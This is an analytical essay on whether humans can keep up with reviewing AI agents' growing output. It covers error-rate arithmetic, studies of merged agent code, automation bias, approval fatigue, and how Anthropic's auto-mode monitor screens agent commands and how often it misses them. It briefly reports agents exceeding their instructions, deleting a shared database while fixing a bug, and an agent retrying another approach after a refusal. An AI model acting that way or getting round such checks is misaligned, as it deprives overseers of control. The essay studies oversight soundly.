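At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers and researchers couldn't read it all. Nobody needs to read all of it, because agents produce plenty of text that is useless once the task is done, such as failed attempts and throwaway scripts. But 250 words a minute, though comfortable for ordinary prose, is much too fast for checking a contract or code. The estimates show that employees have to choose what to read, but they don't show how much of the important output goes unread.

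The 80% figure is harder to interpret. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether idle agents matter to the business. A waiting agent uses little computing power, so the main drawback is the delay, which may matter little if the task wasn't urgent. If the figure includes nights, ordinary working hours could account for most of it. For example, an agent that works for three hours, stops at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. the next day has spent 83% of the session waiting.

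Running many agents at once also increases the share of time each one spends waiting, even if no work is lost. Suppose each agent works for six minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's time. Three agents keep the person fully busy, handling 20 requests an hour, and each agent waits for three minutes out of every nine, or a third of the time. With ten agents, the person still handles 20 requests an hour, so output doesn't increase, but each agent gets a turn only every 30 minutes and waits 80% of the time.

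In this example the person's attention is the bottleneck, as the study concludes. But the waiting time alone can't establish that, because an agent also waits when its user is asleep, is in a meeting or has lost interest in the task. How people spend their working hours is better evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that *meta-work*, the work of managing agents, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions and was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for groups of agents, giving agents performance reviews and building an agent to sort the requests that other agents send.

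Much of this load comes from tasks other than review, such as answering an agent's questions or deciding which of its requests is urgent, so a perfect automatic reviewer would remove only part of it. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and the increase is 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. The company's rapid growth explains some of the increase. The rest fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that decisions take up more of the day once the work itself goes faster.

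### Why Faros found more damage

Data from Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics, show much worse results after code is written. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers and, as Osmani explains, tracks teams as they moved from low to high use of AI. Faros reports that developers completed 66% more epics and 33.7% more tasks, but that production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

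Reviews at these companies became slower and less common. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, cites Faros figures showing that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Overloaded reviewers can cause both trends, since changes merged without review don't add to the measured waiting time.

The 31.3% is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common unreviewed merges are. If one merge in ten skipped review before, a 31.3% higher share would be about one in eight. If the figure counts merges rather than their share of the total, some of the increase comes from developers merging more.

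Several differences between the datasets could explain why Faros found more harm than Chen and Stratton. Chen and Stratton measure the effect of a firm adopting agents, averaged over all its engineers, including those who hardly use them. Faros looks at teams that came to use AI heavily. If heavy use causes most of the damage, both findings could be right. A team may also increase its use of AI because it has just started an ambitious new product, which would cause more incidents with or without AI. Chen and Stratton's comparison with other firms is designed to remove such influences, though it can't remove all of them.

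The measures of harm differ too. Chen and Stratton count bug reports per developer, and a report may describe anything from a misspelt label to a crash. Faros counts incidents, which are failures in live use. A firm could receive the same number of bug reports as before while more of them describe serious failures. But Faros also reports a rise in bugs, which Hyrax puts at 54% per developer, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

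Finished work is also hard to compare between the two sources. In the Faros data, completed epics rose 66% and tasks rose 33.7%, which suggests that each epic now contains fewer tasks. If so, the rise in epics overstates how much more the teams built. The rise in tasks is still well above Chen and Stratton's 13.7% for resolved issues, perhaps again because Faros follows heavier users.

Faros has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for measuring engineering work, and a company worried about hidden damage from AI has a reason to buy them. That doesn't make its figures wrong. Jellyfish sells similar tools, but two outside economists did the analysis, and Jellyfish checked their paper only for confidential information. Their study is more reliable for the average effect of adopting agents. The Faros data are more useful as a warning about teams that use AI more heavily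 than their checks can handle.

Open-source projects differ from both groups of companies. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, all from public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). It found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but the sample included few pull requests from each tool. Codex's pull requests were merged after a median of 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read them carefully. Many small public projects have only one active developer, with nobody else to ask for a review, so these figures are a poor guide to companies with review rules.

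### Security flaws waiting for a fix

AI has also sped up the search for security flaws, where the work is finished only when a flaw is fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). By that count, about 4% of the flaws have a confirmed fix.

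After reading a report, the maintainers must confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, make sure it doesn't break anything and publish a new version. An agent can draft the repair, as Langton's agents did for Effect, but somebody has to review that too. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a company can send them thousands of reports without supplying the time needed to handle them.

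The 4% may understate the maintainers' progress. They have had little time to resolve recent reports, and they may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Monthly counts of new reports and fixes would show whether they are catching up.

A backlog of security flaws is also more dangerous than a backlog of features. Users only have to wait for an unfinished feature, but an unrepaired flaw is already in the software they run. An attacker with a similar model could find it before the maintainers get to the report.

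## Whether AI output is reliable enough to use unread

A long review queue would matter much less if nearly everything in it were right. The number of errors that get through depends on more than how often the AI is wrong, though. On average it is

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of items, e is the share that contain an error and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

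| Items (N) | Error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (c) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 70% | 3 |
| 500 | 10% | 70% | 15 |
| 500 | 10% | 30% | 35 |
| 500 | 10% | none (no review) | 50 |
| 500 | 0.6% | none (no review) | 3 |

In the third row, output has grown fivefold and hurried reviewers catch less than half the share of errors they caught before. Nearly 12 times as many errors escape, although the AI is no less reliable. In the last row, nobody reviews the output. For only three errors to get through still, the error rate would have to fall about 17-fold, from 10% to 0.6%.

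If a team stops reviewing output and its volume grows by a factor of v, the error rate has to fall by a factor of v/(1 − c) to make up for the extra volume and the lost review, where c is the share of errors that reviewers caught. A team whose reviewers catch few errors loses less by stopping. If they catch 30% and output doubles, a 2.9-fold reduction in the error rate is enough.

Keeping the number of escaped errors constant is a strict standard. If each item goes to a different customer, a team might accept the same 3% share of faulty items as before, which would let 15 errors escape among 500 items. The stricter standard makes more sense when everything goes into one system that the same few people have to repair.

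Nobody has measured e for ordinary work as a whole. The closest evidence is people's judgments of AI-written code and records of what later happened to such code.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests

For METR (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems alongside 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for that, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

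Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, but others worked and were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The verdicts on human code also show how much depends on taste, because all of those changes had already been merged. The maintainers judged about 85% of them to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable.

The AI models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Current models are much stronger, though test scores may exaggerate the improvement. In METR's data, the share of changes that maintainers would merge grew more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by about 10 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only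 the best model of each period.

The changes in this study were also small, with the human versions altering about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 harder tasks, for which the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of those tasks, but none of the changes METR checked by hand was ready to merge. A bigger change has more places for errors and more requirements that no test covers.

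Benchmark tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI notes that a project's own tests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked. Models may also have seen the benchmark's problems during training, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as a reason to stop using the benchmark. A model that has memorized a solution will look more reliable than it would be on new work.

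### What happened to agents' code after it was merged

Researchers can also count how often accepted code later has to be corrected. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked in popular open-source projects for later changes that edited the same files within 30 days and were labelled as fixes. They then used a language model, which they checked against their own judgements, to decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. About 23% of the agents' merged pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that the model confirmed.

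Over a period when the researchers could compare both groups, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' code probably needed more repair, but the difference could be small.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same public collection of pull requests and counted reverts over 90 days. The two studies rank the agents quite differently:

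| Author of the merged change | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Codex has the most fixes and the fewest reverts, perhaps partly because its users prefer to repair a faulty change rather than undo it. The revert count is also less precise than the fix count. Kraishan counts a revert if someone undid anything in the file that the change had edited most, so some of these reverts probably undid other people's work. That would explain why reverts appear to be several times as common as fixes. The comparison with people isn't fully matched either, because it includes 17,756 changes by Codex, while only 9,750 changes by all agents combined came from the same projects as the human ones.

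The fix rates are also hard to compare. 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code were opened by the same agent that wrote it. Someone working with an agent may merge a first version quickly and submit the correction separately, while a programmer working by hand would have corrected the code before submitting it. That would raise the agents' fix rate even if the final code were no different.

Both studies miss errors that nobody noticed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which code-analysis software found that 22.7% of the problems agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the program. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran such software on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were *code smells*, signs of poor design that may cause trouble later. Bugs were less common but often severe. The rates in both studies are therefore a rough lower limit on how many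 errors escaped. They don't show how many errors the agents made, because reviewers had already rejected or corrected some of the work.

All of this code dates from 2025 or earlier. A more recent finding is that agents' changes at Anthropic were undone no more often than people's. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder. They measured how much of it was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes, and how often it was explicitly reverted. Deletion rates did not differ between the two groups.

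Comparing each engineer with themselves removes the effect of good engineers using agents more, but not the effect of what each engineer chooses to delegate. Agents look better when engineers keep the trickiest changes for themselves, and worse when engineers use them for temporary code, which is soon deleted. The company published only summary figures, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

Even if agents are as reliable as people, that doesn't justify using their code unread. Anthropic's code goes through tests and automated reviews before it merges, so the comparison covers only code that passed those checks. Agents also produce more code. If commits per engineer rise 5.1-fold, as they did at Anthropic, and the error rate and the share of errors caught stay the same, an engineer whose work used to leave ten faults a month would now leave 51.

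Data from other firms also suggest that review still has an effect. Chen and Stratton found in the August version of their study that a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents. Reviewers may have become stricter, or the code may have become worse. If the code became worse, review may be why the number of bug reports stayed flat, and the flat number is weak evidence of what would happen without review.

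### Two tests of current models

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that professionals were paid to do. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

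That is a very fast improvement, but the drop in the error rate depends on the unit of work. The share of projects that fell short went from 97.5% to 58.7%, a fall of about 40%. If each project consisted of 50 steps that all had to be right, and mistakes were independent, a success rate of 2.5% would mean that agents got about 7% of steps wrong, and 41.3% would mean about 1.8%. The error rate per step would have fallen fourfold in 13 months.

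A fourfold fall would be enough for the team whose output doubled and whose reviewers caught 30% of the errors, but it is far short of the 17-fold fall in the table. The calculation is rough, because agents can correct their own early mistakes and real steps aren't independent. But it shows why people who give agents small pieces of work may find them reliable while people who hand over whole projects don't.

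Readers can't infer an error rate for ordinary work from the index. A project counts as a failure if it is slightly worse than the professional's version, even if it contains no mistakes and the client could use it. Most office tasks are also much smaller than a freelance commission, and the person who assigns them can answer questions along the way.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know. In late 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

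A model that guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer can still give fewer wrong answers than one that guesses less, if it knows more. If one model knows 95% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, about 3% of its answers are wrong. If another knows 50% and guesses on 11% of the rest, 5.5% are wrong. The 95% and 50% are invented for illustration. In ordinary work, an agent can often look up a fact or run the code to check it, so these numbers would not apply directly.

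Guessing matters for unread output because a guess looks like any other answer. When a model leaves a question unanswered instead, a person can handle it, and the team can use the rest of the output with more confidence. In the example, the second model leaves 44.5% of the questions unanswered, which creates a lot of work, but the reviewer knows which questions need attention. The first model leaves only 2% unanswered, but 3% of its answers are wrong and look the same as the right ones.

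### Where the errors cluster

Even if a team managed to measure its average error rate, the average could still mislead, because some kinds of work go wrong far more often than others. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. Projects merged 84% of the documentation changes, 64% of the bug fixes and 55% of the changes meant to make a program faster. Projects also reject changes for reasons other than agent failure, such as someone else having already solved the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. If that share held for every kind of task, agents would have clearly failed on about 6% of documentation changes and 16% of performance changes.

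The mix of tasks can change a team's average results even if the model stays the same. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that pull requests written with Claude Code were more likely than people's to involve tests, documentation or tidying up existing code. An average from that sort of work is a poor guide to how agents will do once a team gives them harder jobs.

AI work also fails more often when the user knows little about the task. In a study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session succeeded. With the type and value of the work accounted for, 23% of novices' sessions didn't achieve even partial success, compared with 8 or 9% for users with intermediate expertise or more. Hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, was present in 15% of novices' sessions and 28 to 33% of the others, though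 most sessions without such evidence weren't failures. The ratings may be partly circular, because Claude rates users who correct it as more expert.

If the pattern is real, the people who get the most faulty output are also the least able to recognise it. Putting averages into the formula then gives the wrong answer. Take 100 items, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar:

| | Items | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors |
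|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar work | 50 | 2% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar work | 50 | 18% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Simple averages | 100 | 10% | 70% | 3 |

The averages are the same as in the first example and predict three escaped errors, but the true number is 4.6. Nearly all of them come from the unfamiliar work. If a team stopped reading the familiar half and kept reading the rest, it would let through one error from the familiar half instead of 0.1, and would do half as many reviews.

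That depends on recognising the risky half beforehand. The type of task helps, but the signs in individual changes are weak. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using information available at the time of the merge, and found almost no difference except in the number of commits it took to finish the change. Within the same project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

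### One flaw repeated many times

If a company uses one model to write all its contracts, the same mistake may appear in every one, whereas a hundred people would make different mistakes. Suppose the company produces 1,000 contracts. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about ten will be wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If there is instead a 1% chance that the model misunderstands a clause that appears in all of them, the average is still ten, but either all 1,000 contracts will be wrong or none will.

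Kraishan's data suggest that coding agents have characteristic faults. Software that searches for suspicious patterns found passwords or keys written directly into the code in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 2.2% of people's and 0.5% of those by Codex and Cursor. Claude Code's pull requests were also several times longer, which gave it more opportunities to include them. Across all the agents, such patterns were rarer than in human code.

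Once somebody recognises a flaw shared across many AI outputs, they can search for every copy and correct the instructions that caused it. This makes it easier to fix than separate mistakes by a hundred people, which have to be discovered one at a time. A shared flaw is most dangerous when it causes harm before anyone checks the output.

### How much one error costs

An error rate counts a misspelt label and a deleted database equally, so a few serious failures would hardly affect it, even though they can outweigh thousands of changes that worked. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, has linked serious incidents at Amazon to reliance on AI agents.

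The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how much damage an error does. The table is for a hypothetical team that uses 500 items a week unread and is willing to lose an average of $1,000 a week to errors. The last column, calculated with the earlier sampling formula, shows how many items someone would have to check without finding an error to be 95% sure that the true error rate is low enough.

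| Average loss per error | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free items needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 14 |
| $500 | 0.4% | about 750 |
| $50,000 | 0.004% | about 75,000 |

Many current systems can probably meet the first limit, and a team could confirm it in an afternoon. The second limit is close to the 0.6% in the opening example and well below the rate at which agents' merged code needed fixes in 2025, though newer models may do better. The third might be achievable for some narrow tasks, but a team could hardly confirm that by reading the output. At 500 items a week, 75,000 items would take almost three years to arrive, and the team would probably have changed models several times by then.

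## How well people review when the volume rises

In the formula for escaped errors, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. It falls when people read faster, when errors become rare, when a machine has already given an answer, and when people have approved the same kind of request many times. A rise in AI output can cause all four of these conditions at once.

### Reading speed

Most research on how fast people review code is older than coding agents. In the mid-2000s SmartBear, which sells review software, recorded 2,500 code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. That doesn't prove hurrying was the cause, because people also read faster when code is simple and has few defects.

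Kemerer and Paulk came closer to isolating speed in 2009. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had logged their time and their defects. Review speed still mattered after they allowed for differences in ability. Developers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of its defects, but still missed many. At 200 lines an hour, the 50,000-line feature that one developer wouldn't ship unread would take 250 hours to review.

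AI also makes each change longer. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* describes a team whose average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817 and whose median grew from 66 to 210. The post cites SmartBear's advice to stay below 200 lines because reviewers start to overlook problems above that size. A reviewer who still spends an hour on the average pull request now has to read 817 lines in that time, nearly twice the speed at which Cisco's reviewers fell below average.

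### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with simulated baggage X-rays. Observers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect is very robust and also affects trained radiologists and transport security officers.

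*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test with professionals. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the special session.

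People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A more reliable AI therefore makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose reviewers performed like Wolfe's observers. If half of 1,000 items are wrong, they miss 7% of the 500 errors, or 35. If only 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of the ten errors, or three. The AI makes 50 times fewer errors, but the number missed falls only about 12-fold. That is still a large improvement, and output would have to rise about 12-fold to cancel it. However, the reviewers now read 1,000 items to catch seven errors instead of 465, which makes it harder to stay alert and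 to justify the time.

Reviewing code is quite different from searching a picture for a knife. A reviewer who works out what each line does may be less prone to the effect than someone scanning for a shape. But software can go wrong in far more ways than a game has illegal items, so any particular kind of error is likely to be rarer.

There is no easy cure either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between the stretches of rare ones, but this also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the workload did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planting known errors in a review queue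 may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers' detection than for improving it.

People may miss rare targets for different reasons. Some get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. Others stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, which making people answer more slowly wouldn't fix.

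### When a machine has already answered

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

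| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap somewhat overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it is measured against right suggestions, which probably helped, rather than against no suggestions. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

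Experience gave better protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the last result doesn't show that experts are immune.

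Researchers have begun similar experiments with language models. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, a response counts as automation bias if it matches the model's wrong suggestion. That rule would also count mistakes the resident would have made alone, so the results need a comparison with unaided readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident prose strengthens the bias, but none of the studies it covers had tested this directly.

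The evidence on working programmers is mostly observational. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

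Mitchell and colleagues also note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. A radiologist can write down a rating first, but a programmer would have to design the change before reading the agent's version, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

### Approving one prompt after another

Coding agents ask people to approve actions as well as review code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that these are separate decisions, because an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent might delete a shared database while fixing a bug and still submit a good fix.

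Approval requests interrupt people while they are trying to do something else. Mitchell and colleagues say the user has two jobs, using the agent and supervising it, and argue that repeated requests lead to *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving without examining. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had grown less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

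Careful users have trouble too, because a prompt usually shows a command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. An uninformative prompt contributed to the problem in 31 of the study's 290 reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Prompts also give little idea of which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger.

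Anthropic has published the most data on this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. That share had reached 97% by August 2026. Most prompts are for routine commands, so the settings people choose are better evidence of how closely they review. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

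Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to get that far.

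Anthropic's automatic check, *auto mode*, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It works roughly as follows:

1. Actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead unchecked.
2. A language model looks at every other action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into agreeing.
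3. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful.
4. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block.

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If they had done as well on those 116 as on the whole set, they would have caught about 16, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

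The experiment is a poor guide to how well a careful person can review. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that switching to the automatic check would arguably be a step backwards for people who already examine every request closely. Few users seem to do this.

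Reviewers may fall into a similar habit with whole pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents over seven months in 2025. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, even though the pull requests weren't getting smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

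Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for the rise in approvals is habit under a growing workload, because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments, and the agents were updated during those months. The study didn't measure code quality, so better code remains a possible explanation. The time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a longer queue rather than slower reading.

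### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

These experiments deal with lapses of attention over hours or months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable at it. They can't automate everything, so they leave the operator the parts that were too difficult to automate. The operator must also watch a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person, and people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong.

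When an automated system goes wrong, the operator has to take over in unusual and difficult conditions. By then their skills have faded through lack of use, and they have only a vague idea of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument is about experts who gradually lose the ability to review, whereas the missing junior loop concerns people who never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to agents, citing research in several fields that links sustained use of AI to fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. They add that careless approval could reinforce itself if companies train models on their users' decisions, because a model would learn that a bad action was acceptable. They recommend rotating reviewers,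 training people to recognise their own fatigue, and reserving work that keeps skills in use.

The plant operators Bainbridge described had minutes to understand a failure. A programmer who finds a fault in a pull request can usually spend a day relearning the code, or ask an agent to explain it, so fading skill slows review before making it impossible. Someone supervising an agent that is changing a live system is in a position closer to the plant operators'. It is unclear how quickly programmers lose their skill at reviewing, since much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work or from self-reports.

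### Where reviewers kept up

At many firms, reviewers seem to have become more thorough as volume rose. Across the 655 firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviews took longer once they had started and received more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests to open-source projects with no recorded review fell steadily over the period it covers, although agents' changes still got less review than people's.

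*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. AI agents' wordy code could explain some of the decline, because longer changes lower the rate even if each one gets as many comments as before. But the rate also fell for changes with no sign of AI use, so wordy code can't be the only cause.

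He and colleagues found both patterns inside one company, the one that set out to double its merged pull requests. By April 2026, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, but because volume had grown so much, the number with a comment still rose about 1.7-fold. The typical reviewer continued to write about three commented reviews a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment doubled.

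The reviewers seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of careful reading, and the extra work went through on silent approvals or automated checks. AI-written pull requests even received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Counting those comments and counting silent approvals would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether reviewers were diligent or rubber-stamping.

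The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly at this company, so thinner review did no visible damage. Automated reviews, which rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests, may have caught some of the errors that people missed, but they may not save people much effort. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, developers who used AI for reviewing had at least as much difficulty with the volume as those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were more likely to use it.

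Knowing the code probably explains some of the difference between the careful and careless reviewers. People who already knew the code did most of the reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms, whereas Anthropic's testers had never seen the code they were reviewing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. A person who knows the system starts with an idea of what the change should look like and can compare the AI's version with it.

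People also have little reason to examine requests closely if refusing them changes nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a gate that stops the work from an advisory review, where the agent can continue despite a recorded rejection. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A maintainer who closes a pull request, by contrast, knows that it won't be merged.

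Reviewers also need time set aside for review. The firms Chen and Stratton studied moved a lot of labour into it, but the company He and colleagues studied set a target only for merged pull requests, which gives nobody a reason to read slowly. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review. Otherwise reviewers make that decision themselves by approving changes they haven't read, and those changes are recorded as checked.

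## How waiting times affect the focus and output of the person supervising

People who supervise agents can also lose focus while they wait for the next result. Faster AI shortens those waits, so it could make supervision easier even though it produces more to check. How much it helps depends on what people do while they wait and how many agents they run.

### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits

Software designers often work with three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instant. Up to about one second, people notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After about ten seconds, they want to do something else. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen described these limits in 1993, in a passage that the blogger Duke quotes. Nielsen also advised designers to tell users when the computer is likely to finish, especially if the wait varies a lot.

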